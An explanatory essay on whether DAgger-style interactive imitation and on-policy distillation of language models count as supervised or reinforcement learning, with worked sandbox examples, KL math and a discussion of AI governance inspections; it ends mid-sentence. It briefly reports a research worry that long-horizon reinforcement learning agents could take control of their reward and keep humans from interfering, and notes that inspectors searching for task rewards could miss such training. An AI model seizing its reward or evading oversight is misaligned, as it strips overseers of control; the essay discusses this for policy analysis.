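# Interactive imitation and on-policy distillation: supervised learning, reinforcement learning, or neither

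## What the methods do and why their classification matters

Interactive imitation and on-policy distillation are closely related ways of training an AI model. In both, the model being trained, called the student, attempts a task on its own. A teacher, usually a stronger model but sometimes a person, then either supplies the action it would have taken at each point or scores the student's actions. Training on this feedback moves the student towards the teacher's behaviour. Interactive imitation is the older name, associated mainly with DAgger, an algorithm from 2011. On-policy distillation is the form used for language models, and Song and Zheng (2026) trace its motivation to DAgger in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*.

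Interactive imitation and on-policy distillation don't fit neatly into either supervised learning or reinforcement learning. Supervised learning trains a model on correct answers that somebody supplies, while reinforcement learning uses a score for how well the model's own attempts turned out. On-policy distillation resembles reinforcement learning in that the student model practises on its own attempts, but nobody has to compute a score for the task, and the teacher provides something much like a correct answer. The classification is mostly a matter of taste for engineers, but it matters if a law or treaty restricts reinforcement learning of autonomous agents and somebody has to check whether training runs comply.

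### One attempt at a failing test

Suppose a small language model has to fix a program in a code sandbox, an isolated computer with the program, its tests, and tools for reading files, editing them and running the tests. One function splits a list into pages of ten items but rounds the number of pages down, so a list of 25 items loses its last five and a test fails.

The sandbox is the *environment*, meaning whatever responds to the model's actions. An *action* is what the model does at its turn, here a command or an edit, though the arithmetic of training usually treats every token (a word or piece of a word) as a separate action. The *state* is the situation in which the model acts. In practice, this is the text in front of the model (the bug report, its earlier commands and their output), though strictly it also includes files the model has never opened. A *policy* is the rule that gives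 each possible action a probability in each state, and a language model's policy is its probabilities for the next token. A *rollout* is the record of one complete run, and a *task reward* is a score for how well the run went. *SWE-OPD* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained models on real software repositories in much this way and counts an attempt as a success only if every required test passes.

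When the student tries, it runs the tests and opens the right file, but then makes a bad edit. It pads the list with blank items until the length is a multiple of ten, instead of rounding the page count up. The failing test now passes, but two others break, and the student uses up its remaining turns without undoing the damage.

*Behaviour cloning* does not use this attempt. The teacher fixes the bug itself, and the training program raises the probability that the student gives to each token the teacher wrote. For language models, this is supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's rollouts. The data include neither the padding mistake nor the resulting repository with two newly broken tests, so the student gets no training on how to recover if it makes the same mistake again.

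Reinforcement learning keeps the attempt and grades it. The checker runs the full test suite, finds failures and returns a zero. The model usually learns from this grade through a *policy gradient*, which raises or lowers the probability of each sampled action in proportion to a number called the advantage. Typically the training program compares several attempts at the same bug, and an attempt that did worse than average gets a negative advantage on all its tokens, including those that sensibly opened the right file. Thinking Machines, an AI company that offers a training service, makes this its main complaint about reinforcement learning in its post *On-Policy Distillation*: the student learns that the answer was wrong but not where it went wrong.

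Teacher scoring also uses the student's own attempt, but not the grade at the end. The training program feeds the student's transcript to the teacher, which returns the probability it would have given each of the student's tokens at that point. Suppose the student gave 50% to the token that began the command to open the file, and the teacher gives it 70%. The log of the teacher's probability divided by the student's is +0.34, so training pushes the token's probability up slightly. If the student gave 60% to the first token of the padding edit and the teacher gives it 3%, the log ratio is −3.0, so training pushes the probability down hard at the exact point where the attempt went wrong.

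The same pattern appears in a real transcript that Thinking Machines published. A small model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher penalised the tokens that opened the misleading phrases, but not the wrong final answer, because that answer was entirely predictable from the reasoning before it. A teacher scores each step given everything before it, so a low penalty is no evidence that the answer is right.

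Teachers can also provide labels instead of scores. The teacher reads the transcript up to the bad edit and writes the edit it would have made, "round up", and the student trains on that edit as a target. This method doesn't need access to the teacher's probabilities, and it is closer to DAgger than scoring is. *CRJudgeBench* (2026), a study of models that judge code reviews, uses verified teacher actions of this kind.

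In the sandbox case, no one has to run a final check on the student's work, and He and colleagues kept failed and unfinished attempts in their training data. But the sandbox still ran the tests whenever the student asked it to, and the output went into the transcript that both models condition on. He and colleagues exclude tool output from the loss (the quantity that training minimises), so the student does not train to predict test logs. The teacher can still use the logs when it scores the student's work. No step turns a test result into a number for the update, but it is disputed whether the teacher's scores reflect the test result anyway.

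### Two ways to measure the gap

"Matching the teacher" needs a definition of distance, and there are two common ones. Write $q(a \mid s)$ for the teacher's probability of action $a$ in state $s$, and $p(a \mid s)$ for the student's. Then

$$\text{forward KL} = \sum_a q(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{q(a \mid s)}{p(a \mid s)}, \qquad \text{reverse KL} = \sum_a p(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{p(a \mid s)}{q(a \mid s)}.$$

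Forward and reverse KL divergence are both zero when the student and teacher agree. Forward KL averages over the teacher's choices, so it penalizes neglecting something the teacher would do. Reverse KL instead penalizes doing something the teacher would not, because it averages over the student's choices.

Forward and reverse KL can rank the same two students in opposite orders. Suppose there are two good ways to fix the page count and one bad one, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. A narrow student has learned only one of the good fixes and gives them 96%, 2% and 2%. A scattered student knows both but often blunders, and gives them 30%, 30% and 40%. Forward KL is 1.24 for the narrow student and 0.42 for the scattered one, so it ranks the scattered student higher. Reverse KL is 0.58 for the narrow student and 0.90 for the scattered one, so it ranks the narrow student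 higher. The reverse KL ranking seems more sensible for a model that has to take fifty actions in a row in a sandbox, because knowing a second good fix doesn't make up for a 40% chance of wrecking the repository.

Behaviour cloning corresponds to forward KL. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) derives the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss from the forward KL on the teacher's own text by replacing the sum over all tokens with the one token the teacher wrote and dropping the part that does not depend on the student. On-policy distillation more often uses reverse KL, and according to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the most common implementation scores only the token the student sampled. This pairing is only conventional. Helwig's *On-Policy Distillation (OPD)*, part of the documentation for the training library verl, describes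 a forward-KL variant that also runs on the student's own rollouts, so the direction of the KL does not show whether a method is behaviour cloning or on-policy distillation.

### Three questions that get run together

When people argue about how to classify these methods, they tend to mix up three things: which policy produced the states the student trains on, what signal the student gets in those states, and how often it gets one.

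| Training | Who produced the states | What the signal is | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | The teacher | The teacher's action, as the target | Every token |
| Reinforcement learning | The student | A task reward | Usually once per attempt |
| On-policy distillation | The student | The teacher's probabilities or its preferred action | Every token, or every labelled step |

Thinking Machines has a similar table with only two columns, one for who did the sampling and one for whether the signal is dense or sparse. On those two columns on-policy distillation looks like a neat cross, with one property from each parent. The middle column above is the one that causes trouble, because there it matches neither parent exactly. (The two-column table does not help with this. It files the signal under "reward" for all three methods, supervised fine-tuning included.)

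The source of the training text, the type of training signal and the frequency of that signal can vary independently. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) compares two kinds of distillation that differ only in whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) points out that full teacher probabilities can be used on both old recordings and fresh student attempts. The frequency of the signal cannot determine whether a method is reinforcement learning, since process reward modelling, an established kind of reinforcement learning, scores every step of a solution.

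The question about states also has in-between answers. Song and Zheng note that a rollout from an earlier version of the student was on-policy when it was collected but goes stale as training continues, even if the teacher scores it again. He et al. tried an extreme version of this. They collected all the rollouts once from the untrained student and computed all the teacher scores in advance, and the students still improved on every benchmark tested. By the strict definition, such a run is on-policy only for the first update.

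Mixing the questions up also makes experiments hard to interpret. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a student model with 9 billion parameters was trained to resolve real software issues and tested on SWE-bench Verified. Before this training, the student resolved 57.9% of the issues. Fine-tuning on the teacher's rollouts lowered that to 54.8%, while training on the student's own rollouts, scored by the teacher, raised it to between 60.5% and 61.7%, depending on the loss. The student's states may not explain the whole difference, because the signal also changed from the teacher's written tokens to the teacher's probabilities. The fine-tuning run also kept the teacher's failures, and He and colleagues say that filtering them out would probably close part of the gap. The table lists reinforcement learning at 59.2%, but that run falls outside the controlled comparison, so the gap between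 it and teacher scoring is weak evidence about either method.

### What an inspector would want to know

Several proposals for governing AI would allow useful tools and forbid general autonomous agents. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*, would permit what it calls Tool AI but forbid systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable all at once. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose barring developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and single out reinforcement learning agents with long horizons as particularly dangerous. They worry that such an agent has an incentive to take control of its own reward and keep humans from interfering.

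Michael Cohen, one of those researchers, said in an interview with the Center for AI Policy that we would be "in much better shape" with imitation learners than with reinforcement learners. Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend that position at length in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. If they are right, how we classify a training run matters a great deal. But their argument concerns models that imitate *humans*, and the teacher in on-policy distillation is usually another model, often one that was trained with reinforcement learning. According to He and colleagues, this is the normal case in industry, where developers use the method to merge several specialist models into one. Cohen and Hutter's conclusion would need further argument to cover a student trained by such a teacher.

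An inspector enforcing such a line might check a developer's declared training recipe for *agentic reinforcement learning*, meaning many actions in an environment with updates on a task reward. Such a check is at least conceivable. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists automated review of training code and experiment logs among 28 possible ways to verify a ban on AI research, but leaves open which research the ban should cover. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that could let states prove to each other which training techniques they use. But a search for task rewards would miss the sandbox student above, even though it took many actions in an environment and trained on its own attempts. No published inspection rule seems to mention interactive imitation or on-policy distillation by name.

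Developers would also have a reason to prefer on-policy distillation even if they had no wish to evade a rule. Thinking Machines cites results from the team behind the Qwen models in which a student reached 67.6% on a mathematics competition benchmark after 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning, and 74.4% after 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation. The second figure for GPU hours presumably excludes the compute used to make the teacher. The name of the recipe also would not establish how a model was trained. Helwig describes a setting in verl, on by default, that adds an ordinary task-reward loss to the distillation loss.

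There are three main views on how the inspector should treat such a run. The first is that it is supervised learning, because the teacher supplies a target at each state and the student fits it, whoever produced the states. The second is that it is reinforcement learning, because the student samples its own actions and the update can treat the teacher's probabilities as a reward. The third is that rules should depend on compute, capability or how the system interacts with the world, rather than on the name of the algorithm. For example, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets its main limits by the amount of training compute.

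## The case that these methods are supervised learning

People who count interactive imitation as supervised learning point out that it has all the usual parts. The input is a state, the label is the action the teacher would take there, and the student fits that label with the same loss functions used to train image classifiers. On this view, the student's choice of which states to visit only affects where the inputs come from. Similarly, a bank might train a fraud detector on transactions that last year's detector flagged and investigators then labelled, and this would not usually be called reinforcement learning.

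Textbooks mostly classify these methods as supervised learning. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, presents DAgger as behaviour cloning plus a loop for collecting more data, and calls each round of retraining supervised learning. He introduces reinforcement learning only for a different imitation method, in which a second network predicts whether a rollout came from the expert or the learner, and the learner is rewarded when the network mistakes its rollouts for the expert's. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, put DAgger in their chapter on behaviour cloning, and one of them, Andrew Bagnell, co-invented the algorithm. But the same survey also aims to explain how imitation learning differs from both supervised learning and reinforcement learning. The chapter placement is therefore weak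 evidence, and what the algorithms do provides a better argument.

### DAgger step by step

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, designed DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) to give the student the practice at recovering from mistakes that behaviour cloning leaves out. It repeats four steps:

1. The student performs the task, and the training program records every state it reaches. In early rounds the teacher may take some of the actions.
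2. The teacher labels each recorded state with the action it would take there, regardless of who acted at the time.
3. The program adds these pairs of states and actions to a dataset that already holds the pairs from earlier rounds.
4. The program trains a new student on the whole dataset, and the next round starts with that student.

After the last round, the developer keeps whichever student did best in validation.

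A *mixing parameter* $\beta_i$, between 0 and 1, controls how much the teacher acts in round $i$. If $\pi^*$ is the teacher's policy and $\hat\pi_i$ is the current student's, the policy that collects the data is

$$\pi_i = \beta_i\,\pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\,\hat\pi_i.$$

As Santana explains, this is a weighted coin toss at every step, not an average of two actions. The teacher acts with probability $\beta_i$, and otherwise the student does. Averaging their actions could steer into a tree if the teacher wanted to pass it on the left and the student on the right. Usually $\beta_1 = 1$, so the first round consists of ordinary demonstrations. After that, $\beta_i$ can shrink by a constant factor each round or drop straight to zero. The teacher's help is useful because an early student may spend most of its time in states that a better student would never visit. The theory requires only that the average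 of $\beta_i$ over all rounds goes to zero.

Suppose DAgger is applied to the page-count bug from the sandbox example. In round one, the teacher fixes the bug and the student trains on the teacher's actions. In round two, the student makes its padding mistake. The teacher then labels the transcript, writing "round up" where the student padded the list and "undo the padding" where the two tests had just failed. DAgger adds these labels to the dataset, so the student in round three has trained on an example of recovering from its own mistake.

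Ross and colleagues emphasise that DAgger lets people reuse existing supervised learning algorithms. In the simplest version, the user only has to choose which algorithm to use. They call the underlying task a "non-i.i.d. supervised learning problem". Supervised learning usually assumes that training examples are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that they come from a fixed source the model cannot influence. DAgger breaks that assumption because the student's behaviour determines which examples arrive, and most of the theory Ross and colleagues develop addresses this problem.

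### A hundred mistakes or one

Suppose a task takes $T$ steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1 depending on how badly it goes. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total cost of policy $\pi$, and $\epsilon$ for the rate at which the student disagrees with the teacher. For behaviour cloning, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate on the *teacher's* states, the older bound is

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

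The $T^2$ factor comes from assuming the worst case after a mistake. The student has $T$ chances to make a mistake, and after one it may reach states unlike those it trained on and get every remaining step wrong, adding up to $T$ errors.

For a student with error rate $\epsilon$ on the states that *it* reaches, Ross and colleagues prove a different bound:

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon,$$

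where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards.

With 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the behaviour cloning bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100 mistakes. A run of 100 steps cannot contain more than 100 mistakes, so the bound guarantees nothing here. If one mistake sets the learner back about one step, the other bound is 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1 mistake.

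A cloned student can do better than its bound guarantees and still do badly. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts a sequence, using each prediction as an input to the next. With 100 steps and a 1% error rate, his formula gives about 29 mistakes. The formula matches a model that slips once and then gets everything wrong until another slip cancels the first.

The short proof of the better bound shows where $u$ comes from. It starts with a run in which the teacher takes all 100 steps. Next, the student takes step 1 and the teacher the other 99, then the student takes steps 1 and 2, and so on until the student takes all of them. Each change gives the student one more step, in a state that it reached by itself. The student disagrees with the teacher there 1% of the time on average, and each disagreement makes the run worse by at most $u$. The 100 changes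 together therefore make it worse by at most 100 × 1% × $u$ on average.

The size of $u$, and therefore DAgger's theoretical advantage, depends on how easily the teacher can recover from the student's mistakes in a given task. If the worst thing the student could do in the sandbox were the padding edit, a mistake would waste two turns, one to make it and one to undo it, so $u$ and the bound would both be 2. But if the student can delete the only copy of the repository, the teacher cannot recover, so $u$ is close to 100 and the bound is no better than the one for behaviour cloning.

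The comparison of 100 with 1 also slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because the two error rates are measured on different states. A student's own states are messier than the teacher's, so a student that reaches 1% error on clean demonstrations may not reach it on the states it visits itself. Later theorists have also questioned how much the $T^2$ bound implies about behaviour cloning as practised now.

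### The reduction to online learning

The better bound requires a student with a low error rate on the states it reaches itself. But retraining the student changes which states it reaches, and it may do badly on the new ones. It isn't obvious that repeated retraining ever converges.

Ross and colleagues deal with this through a *reduction*, which means turning a problem into another one that people already know how to solve. In this case the other problem is online learning. A learner picks a policy, then finds out the loss function for that round, then picks another policy, and so on. The losses can change from round to round in any way at all, even maliciously. The learner's *regret* is the difference between its average loss and the average loss of the single policy that would have been best in hindsight. An algorithm is *no-regret* if this difference goes to zero as the number of rounds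 $N$ grows:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi_i)\;-\;\min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi)\;\le\;\gamma_N,\qquad \gamma_N\to 0.$$

To apply this to DAgger, let $\ell_i(\pi)$ be how much policy $\pi$ disagrees with the teacher on the states that student $i$ visited. Then $\ell_i(\pi_i)$ is student $i$'s error on its own states, which is exactly what the bound needs. Write $\epsilon_N$ for the error of the best single policy on all the states collected over the $N$ rounds. If the algorithm is no-regret, the students' average error on their own states is at most $\epsilon_N + \gamma_N$. At least one student must be as good as the average, so at least one of them has an error of at most $\epsilon_N + \gamma_N$ on its own states. (Having the teacher act in some rounds adds another term, which also vanishes if $\beta_i$ shrinks fast enough.)

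DAgger retrains on all the data collected so far, which makes it a form of follow-the-leader, an online algorithm that picks the policy that has done best up to now in each round. Follow-the-leader is no-regret if the loss is strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped with no flat parts. This is why DAgger keeps its old data. A student trained only on the latest batch could fix its newest mistakes but bring back older ones. Using the no-regret property, the full theorem gives the $uT\epsilon_N$ bound plus a constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$.

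Strong convexity was a reasonable assumption for the simple linear models of 2011, but it fails for neural networks. For language models, the theorem therefore explains why the method might work without guaranteeing that it will. The guarantee is also weak if $\epsilon_N$ is large, which happens when no student of the given size can copy the teacher across all those states.

### A kart, a plumber and some handwriting

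Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space so that the kart can fall off. A human supplied the correct steering for each game image, and the student was a linear controller that steered five times a second. With behaviour cloning, extra laps of demonstration did not help, because the laps were nearly identical and none included a recovery from the edge. DAgger trained on one lap per round, about 1,000 images, and by round 15 its student never fell off. An earlier iterative method by two of the same researchers still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

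The second game was Super Mario Bros., where the teacher was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. The student saw only features of the screen. The cloned student often got stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped well before reaching one, so its demonstrations never included Mario standing against a wall. DAgger's students also got stuck at first, but they received labels for that situation and learned to jump out of it. The best version halved $\beta_i$ every round and travelled 3,030 units per stage on average, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300. Dropping $\beta_i$ to zero after the first round gave 2,980, so the mixing made little difference. Learning was slower when $\beta_i$ decayed slowly and the teacher still acted often in later rounds.

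The gains were smaller in a handwriting task, where the model read a word one letter at a time and used its previous guess to help predict the next letter. Accuracy was 82% when the model ignored the previous letter, 83.6% when it was trained with the correct previous letter, and 85.5% with DAgger. That fits the theory, because a wrong guess about one letter changes only a small part of the input for the next one.

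These results are strong evidence that training on the student's own states can help a lot when mistakes compound. They do not help much in deciding whether such training is supervised learning, reinforcement learning, or neither, because they only show that it can help.

### The same recipe for text

Lin, Wohlwend and colleagues (2020), in *Autoregressive Knowledge Distillation through Imitation Learning*, applied DAgger to models that write text. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the environment only appends that token. They pointed out that the dominant way to distil translation models, which trained the student on the teacher's translations, was behaviour cloning.

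The recipe only works if the teacher can still give good advice after the student has written something poor, so they tested this first. On German-to-English translation, their teacher scored 33.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while a small student scored 28.6. When the student began each translation and the teacher finished it, the score was 31.4. The teacher could therefore recover from much, but not all, of the student's poor writing, and $u$ in DAgger's bound measures roughly this property.

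The ImitKD algorithm differs from DAgger in a few practical ways. Each training batch mixes existing translations with fresh text from the student, and the student's share grows over time. The teacher never takes over in the middle of a sentence, because generating text with a large model is slow. For each position in the student's text, it only supplies either its most probable next token or its full set of next-token probabilities. ImitKD also discards old student text, since a growing dataset would make every round take more computation than the last. Each batch counts as one round of online learning, in which the student gets one small update instead of a full retraining.

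The experiments come close to separating the source of the text from the richness of the signal. These are the BLEU scores for one small student on the German-to-English test set, where the teacher scored 34.4:

| | Target is a single teacher token | Target is the teacher's full probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Text written by the teacher | 33.0 | 34.3 |
| Text partly written by the student | 34.1 | 34.8 |

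The remaining text in the bottom row was human translation, so the comparison is imperfect. Using the student's own text added 1.1 points when the teacher supplied one token at a time, but only 0.5 when it supplied full probabilities. Richer labels alone added 1.3 points. Better labels on fixed text may therefore provide some of the benefit that people attribute to training on the student's own attempts.

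The advantage also shrank when demonstrations were plentiful. On an English-to-German dataset with 4.5 million sentence pairs, basic ImitKD and behaviour cloning both scored 25.5 when they searched over several candidate translations. With one twenty-fifth of the data, ImitKD scored 19.0 and behaviour cloning 17.9. That makes sense if enough demonstrations cover most of the states a student will reach.

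Lin and colleagues complicate the supervised view, though, because they describe imitation learning as "an active research area of reinforcement learning". They then contrast it with "reward-based reinforcement learning", which needs a number for how good each state is, so they are using "reinforcement learning" in two senses. The broad sense covers any problem in which a learner's actions affect what it sees next, which clearly includes DAgger. The case for calling these methods supervised learning depends on the narrow sense, learning from rewards, which excludes DAgger. The narrow sense seems right for an inspector, because a rule that used the broad sense would also cover behaviour cloning of a robot arm.

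### Generalized knowledge distillation

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, made the link between old-fashioned distillation and on-policy distillation explicit. Their method, generalized knowledge distillation or GKD, treats the teacher's probabilities as expert labels on whatever text the student is training on. It has two main settings. One is the *student data fraction* $\lambda$, which is the share of the training text that the student writes. The other is the divergence $D$, such as forward or reverse KL. If $p_\theta$ is the student, with parameters $\theta$, and $D_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the gap averaged over the tokens of text $y$ written in response to prompt $x$, the loss is

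$$L(\theta) = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{fixed data}}\big[D_\theta(y\mid x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[D_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

At each training step, the student generates a new batch of responses with probability $\lambda$, and otherwise the program takes a batch from the fixed dataset. The same line of code performs the update in both cases.

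I think the best single argument for the supervised view comes from varying $\lambda$ in GKD. At $\lambda = 0$ with forward KL, GKD is standard distillation on fixed text, which Agarwal and colleagues call "supervised KD". At $\lambda = 1$, it is on-policy distillation. Neither the labels nor the loss changes between the two, so anyone who calls the first supervised learning and the second reinforcement learning has to say at what value of $\lambda$ it changed.

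There is a subtlety in the phrase "the same line of code". When the student writes the text, its parameters appear twice in the loss, once in the gap and once in the choice of what to write. The full gradient of the on-policy part, leaving out the prompt, therefore has two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[D_\theta(y)\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta D_\theta(y)\big]}_{\text{copy the teacher on this text}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[D_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)\big]}_{\text{write different text}}.$$

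GKD keeps only the copying term of the gradient, which treats the student's text as fixed and does not differentiate through the student's sampling. The other term is a policy gradient with disagreement as a negative reward, so it would make the student less likely to write text on which it disagrees with the teacher. Sometimes that would be good, but the student can also reduce disagreement by writing text that is easy to agree about. Song and Zheng note that a method which keeps this term can teach the student to produce short, repetitive or meaningless text unless its designers add safeguards. Agarwal and colleagues say that leaving the term out makes training simpler, more stable and "closer to supervised training".

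DAgger does the same thing, since each retraining step takes the collected states as given. Song and Zheng illustrate the drawback with a constructed example in which matching the teacher token by token gives no correction to an early decision whose harm appears only in later disagreements. But someone worried about long-term planning might see an advantage here, since GKD's update never strengthens an action because of its consequences. The student can still learn far-sighted behaviour by copying a teacher that has it, but the update doesn't select for it directly.

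The experiments used models that are small by current standards, with a T5 teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 million to 800 million. All the students had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, because a student that writes gibberish gives the teacher nothing useful to label. Averaged over the student sizes, the improvement over the starting student from on-policy GKD was 2.1 times that from the usual distillation methods in summarisation, 1.7 times in translation and 1.9 times in arithmetic. In summarisation, on-policy GKD with 5% of the articles and no human-written summaries beat standard distillation with all the articles and summaries. In arithmetic, students trained only on their own solutions beat students trained on a mixture of their own and other solutions, but generating their own solutions roughly doubled the computation needed for training.

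The best divergence depended on the task. Forward KL did well in arithmetic, blends of forward and reverse KL did best in translation, and reverse KL was much better for general instruction-following.

Agarwal and colleagues also describe an optional variant that adds a task reward, with a weight $\alpha$ setting the balance between reward and distillation. They label the reward term in their formula "RL objective" and the other term "generalized on-policy distillation". When $\alpha = 1$, only the distillation term remains. Evidently they saw distillation as something to combine with reinforcement learning rather than as an instance of it, although they also compare the student's training on its own text to the feedback loop in reinforcement learning.

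### A correction is more than a low mark

The argument so far assumes that the teacher supplies the right answer, as it does in DAgger or when it provides its probability for every possible next token. But the usual form of on-policy distillation scores only the token the student sampled. That score measures how good the student's choice was, but doesn't directly show which token would have been better.

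A numerical example shows the difference. Suppose the student has three possible edits, each treated as a single token. It gives a probability of 60% to padding the list, 39% to cutting the list short (also wrong) and 1% to rounding up. The teacher gives them 3%, 2% and 95%. The table shows how one update changes each edit's *logit*, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, with the learning rate left out.

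| Edit | Student | Teacher | Change when matching full probabilities (forward KL) | Change when scoring a sampled padding edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pad the list | 60% | 3% | −0.57 | −1.20 |
| Cut the list short | 39% | 2% | −0.37 | +1.17 |
| Round up | 1% | 95% | +0.94 | +0.03 |

Matching the full probabilities raises the probability of the right edit and lowers that of both wrong ones. Scoring the sampled edit lowers the probability of padding but mostly raises that of the other wrong answer because, as Song and Zheng explain, a low score for one token raises the others in proportion to the probability the student already gives them. Averaged over many attempts, the scores push the student towards the teacher, since rounding up gets a very high score when sampled, but the student samples it only once in a hundred attempts.

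Learning an answer only after happening to produce it seems much closer to trial and error than to fitting a label. The supervised view is therefore strong for DAgger, ImitKD and GKD, but noticeably weaker for the most popular form of on-policy distillation. Developers sometimes choose between full probabilities and sampled tokens for practical reasons such as memory use, so that choice is an awkward basis for a legal distinction.

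### When the teacher reports costs instead of answers

DAgger counts every disagreement with the teacher as equally bad. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) illustrates the problem with a car near a cliff. A student that immediately drives off the cliff makes one mistake. After that, the expert's advice is to go straight, which is very easy to imitate, so the student may agree with the expert almost perfectly.

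Their alternative is AggreVaTe, short for "aggregate values to imitate". The student performs the task up to a random step and then tries some action. The expert finishes the run, and the total cost from the tried action to the end is the expert's *cost-to-go*. The program adds the state, step number, action and cost-to-go to the records from earlier rounds, then trains a new student to pick actions with a low cost-to-go.

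Suppose we score each action in the sandbox by the number of turns used until the tests pass. Rounding up takes 2 turns, one for the edit and one to run the tests. Adding a pointless comment first takes 3, because the expert still has to make the edit and run the tests. Padding the list takes 4, because the expert also has to undo it. Deleting the only copy of the repository uses up all the remaining turns, perhaps 40. DAgger would mark the comment, the padding and the deletion as equally wrong, whereas AggreVaTe would score them 3, 4 and 40.

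Those numbers depend on someone's decision to measure cost by the turns spent before the tests pass. AggreVaTe cannot produce any training records without a task cost. DAgger does not need one, and its guarantee covers any cost between 0 and 1 per step, including one that nobody has written down, because the student only copies the teacher. If AggreVaTe's cost is merely 1 for disagreeing with the expert and 0 for agreeing, the cost-to-go is 1 for a wrong action and 0 for the right one, because the expert then takes over and never disagrees with itself. This is the same label DAgger uses, so everything AggreVaTe adds to DAgger comes from the task cost.

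The extra information takes more runs to collect. A 100-step run gives DAgger 100 labels but gives AggreVaTe only one record, so Ross and Bagnell suggest training with DAgger first and refining the result with AggreVaTe. AggreVaTe can also fail when the expert is much better than the student. If the expert can safely take a short road along a cliff, the expert's cost-to-go favors that road, even for a student that will fall off it but could manage a longer, safer route.

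Ross and Bagnell then let the current student finish the run instead of the expert, and draw the starting states from another source, which need not involve an expert. The result is a reinforcement learning algorithm, and they present it as one. As in DAgger, the program collects examples, stores them and trains a classifier on all of them, and the proof still relies on no-regret online learning. If fitting a classifier to stored examples were enough to make DAgger supervised learning, this algorithm would be supervised learning too. The supervised view therefore has to rest on what the examples contain, which is the right action in DAgger's case and a measured cost in this algorithm's.

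An inspector checking for agentic reinforcement learning would therefore count an AggreVaTe run in the sandbox, since a cost is a reward with the sign flipped, but not a DAgger run with the same student and teacher. The stored data might differ in little more than one column, which holds an action for DAgger and a cost for AggreVaTe. Ross and Bagnell also allow the expert to supply the cost-to-go directly instead of finishing the run, in which case the inspector wouldn't find a checker in the training code.

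## The case that these methods are reinforcement learning

Like AggreVaTe, the most common form of on-policy distillation scores the student's action instead of giving the student the right answer. A policy-gradient update then makes the sampled token more or less likely. The training code contains rollouts, rewards and advantages, so someone who read only the code would probably conclude that it was a reinforcement learning program with a language model as the grader.

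### The Thinking Machines recipe

Thinking Machines built its 2025 version on a reinforcement learning script that already sampled rollouts, computed rewards and made policy-gradient updates. The recipe has four steps:

1. The program connects to the teacher. The teacher only scores text, so the program never computes gradients through it.
2. The student writes rollouts exactly as it would in reinforcement learning, and the program stores the log probability that the student gave each token.
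3. The program sends the rollouts to the teacher, which returns its own log probability for each of the same tokens.
4. The program sets each token's advantage to the teacher's log probability minus the student's, then calls the reinforcement learning loss function.

For the sandbox attempt, the advantages are the log ratios, +0.34 for opening the right file and −3.0 for the padding edit. The loss function is the same whether the advantages come from a teacher or from failing tests. It multiplies each advantage by the student's current probability for the token divided by its probability when the student wrote it. This ratio corrects for any change in the student since then.

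Thinking Machines notes that implementing on-policy distillation can be a "one-line change" to some existing reinforcement learning programs. Many of these programs already compare the student with a second model, usually a copy of the student from before training. They subtract a penalty from the task reward when the student's probabilities drift away from the copy's, which helps keep the student's text sensible. For each token, the penalty is the log of the ratio of the student's probability to the copy's. Replacing the copy with a stronger teacher turns this penalty into the distillation score. The programmer also has to remove the task reward or set it to zero. Otherwise, the student will be trained on both.

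The shared code is good evidence that the methods use the same mechanism, but it isn't enough to classify them as reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning also fits this loss function if the teacher writes the text and every token gets an advantage of 1. On-policy distillation resembles reinforcement learning more closely than supervised fine-tuning does, because the student writes the text and the advantages vary in size and sign.

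### The teacher's probabilities as a reward

One objection is that the teacher's score is not a proper reward. A reward normally depends only on the state and the action, but this score includes the student's own probability, so it changes as the student learns. Rearranging the objective deals with the problem. Write $p_\theta$ for the student, $q$ for the teacher, and $s_t$ for the state in which the student writes token $y_t$. Minimising reverse KL over whole rollouts is the same as maximising

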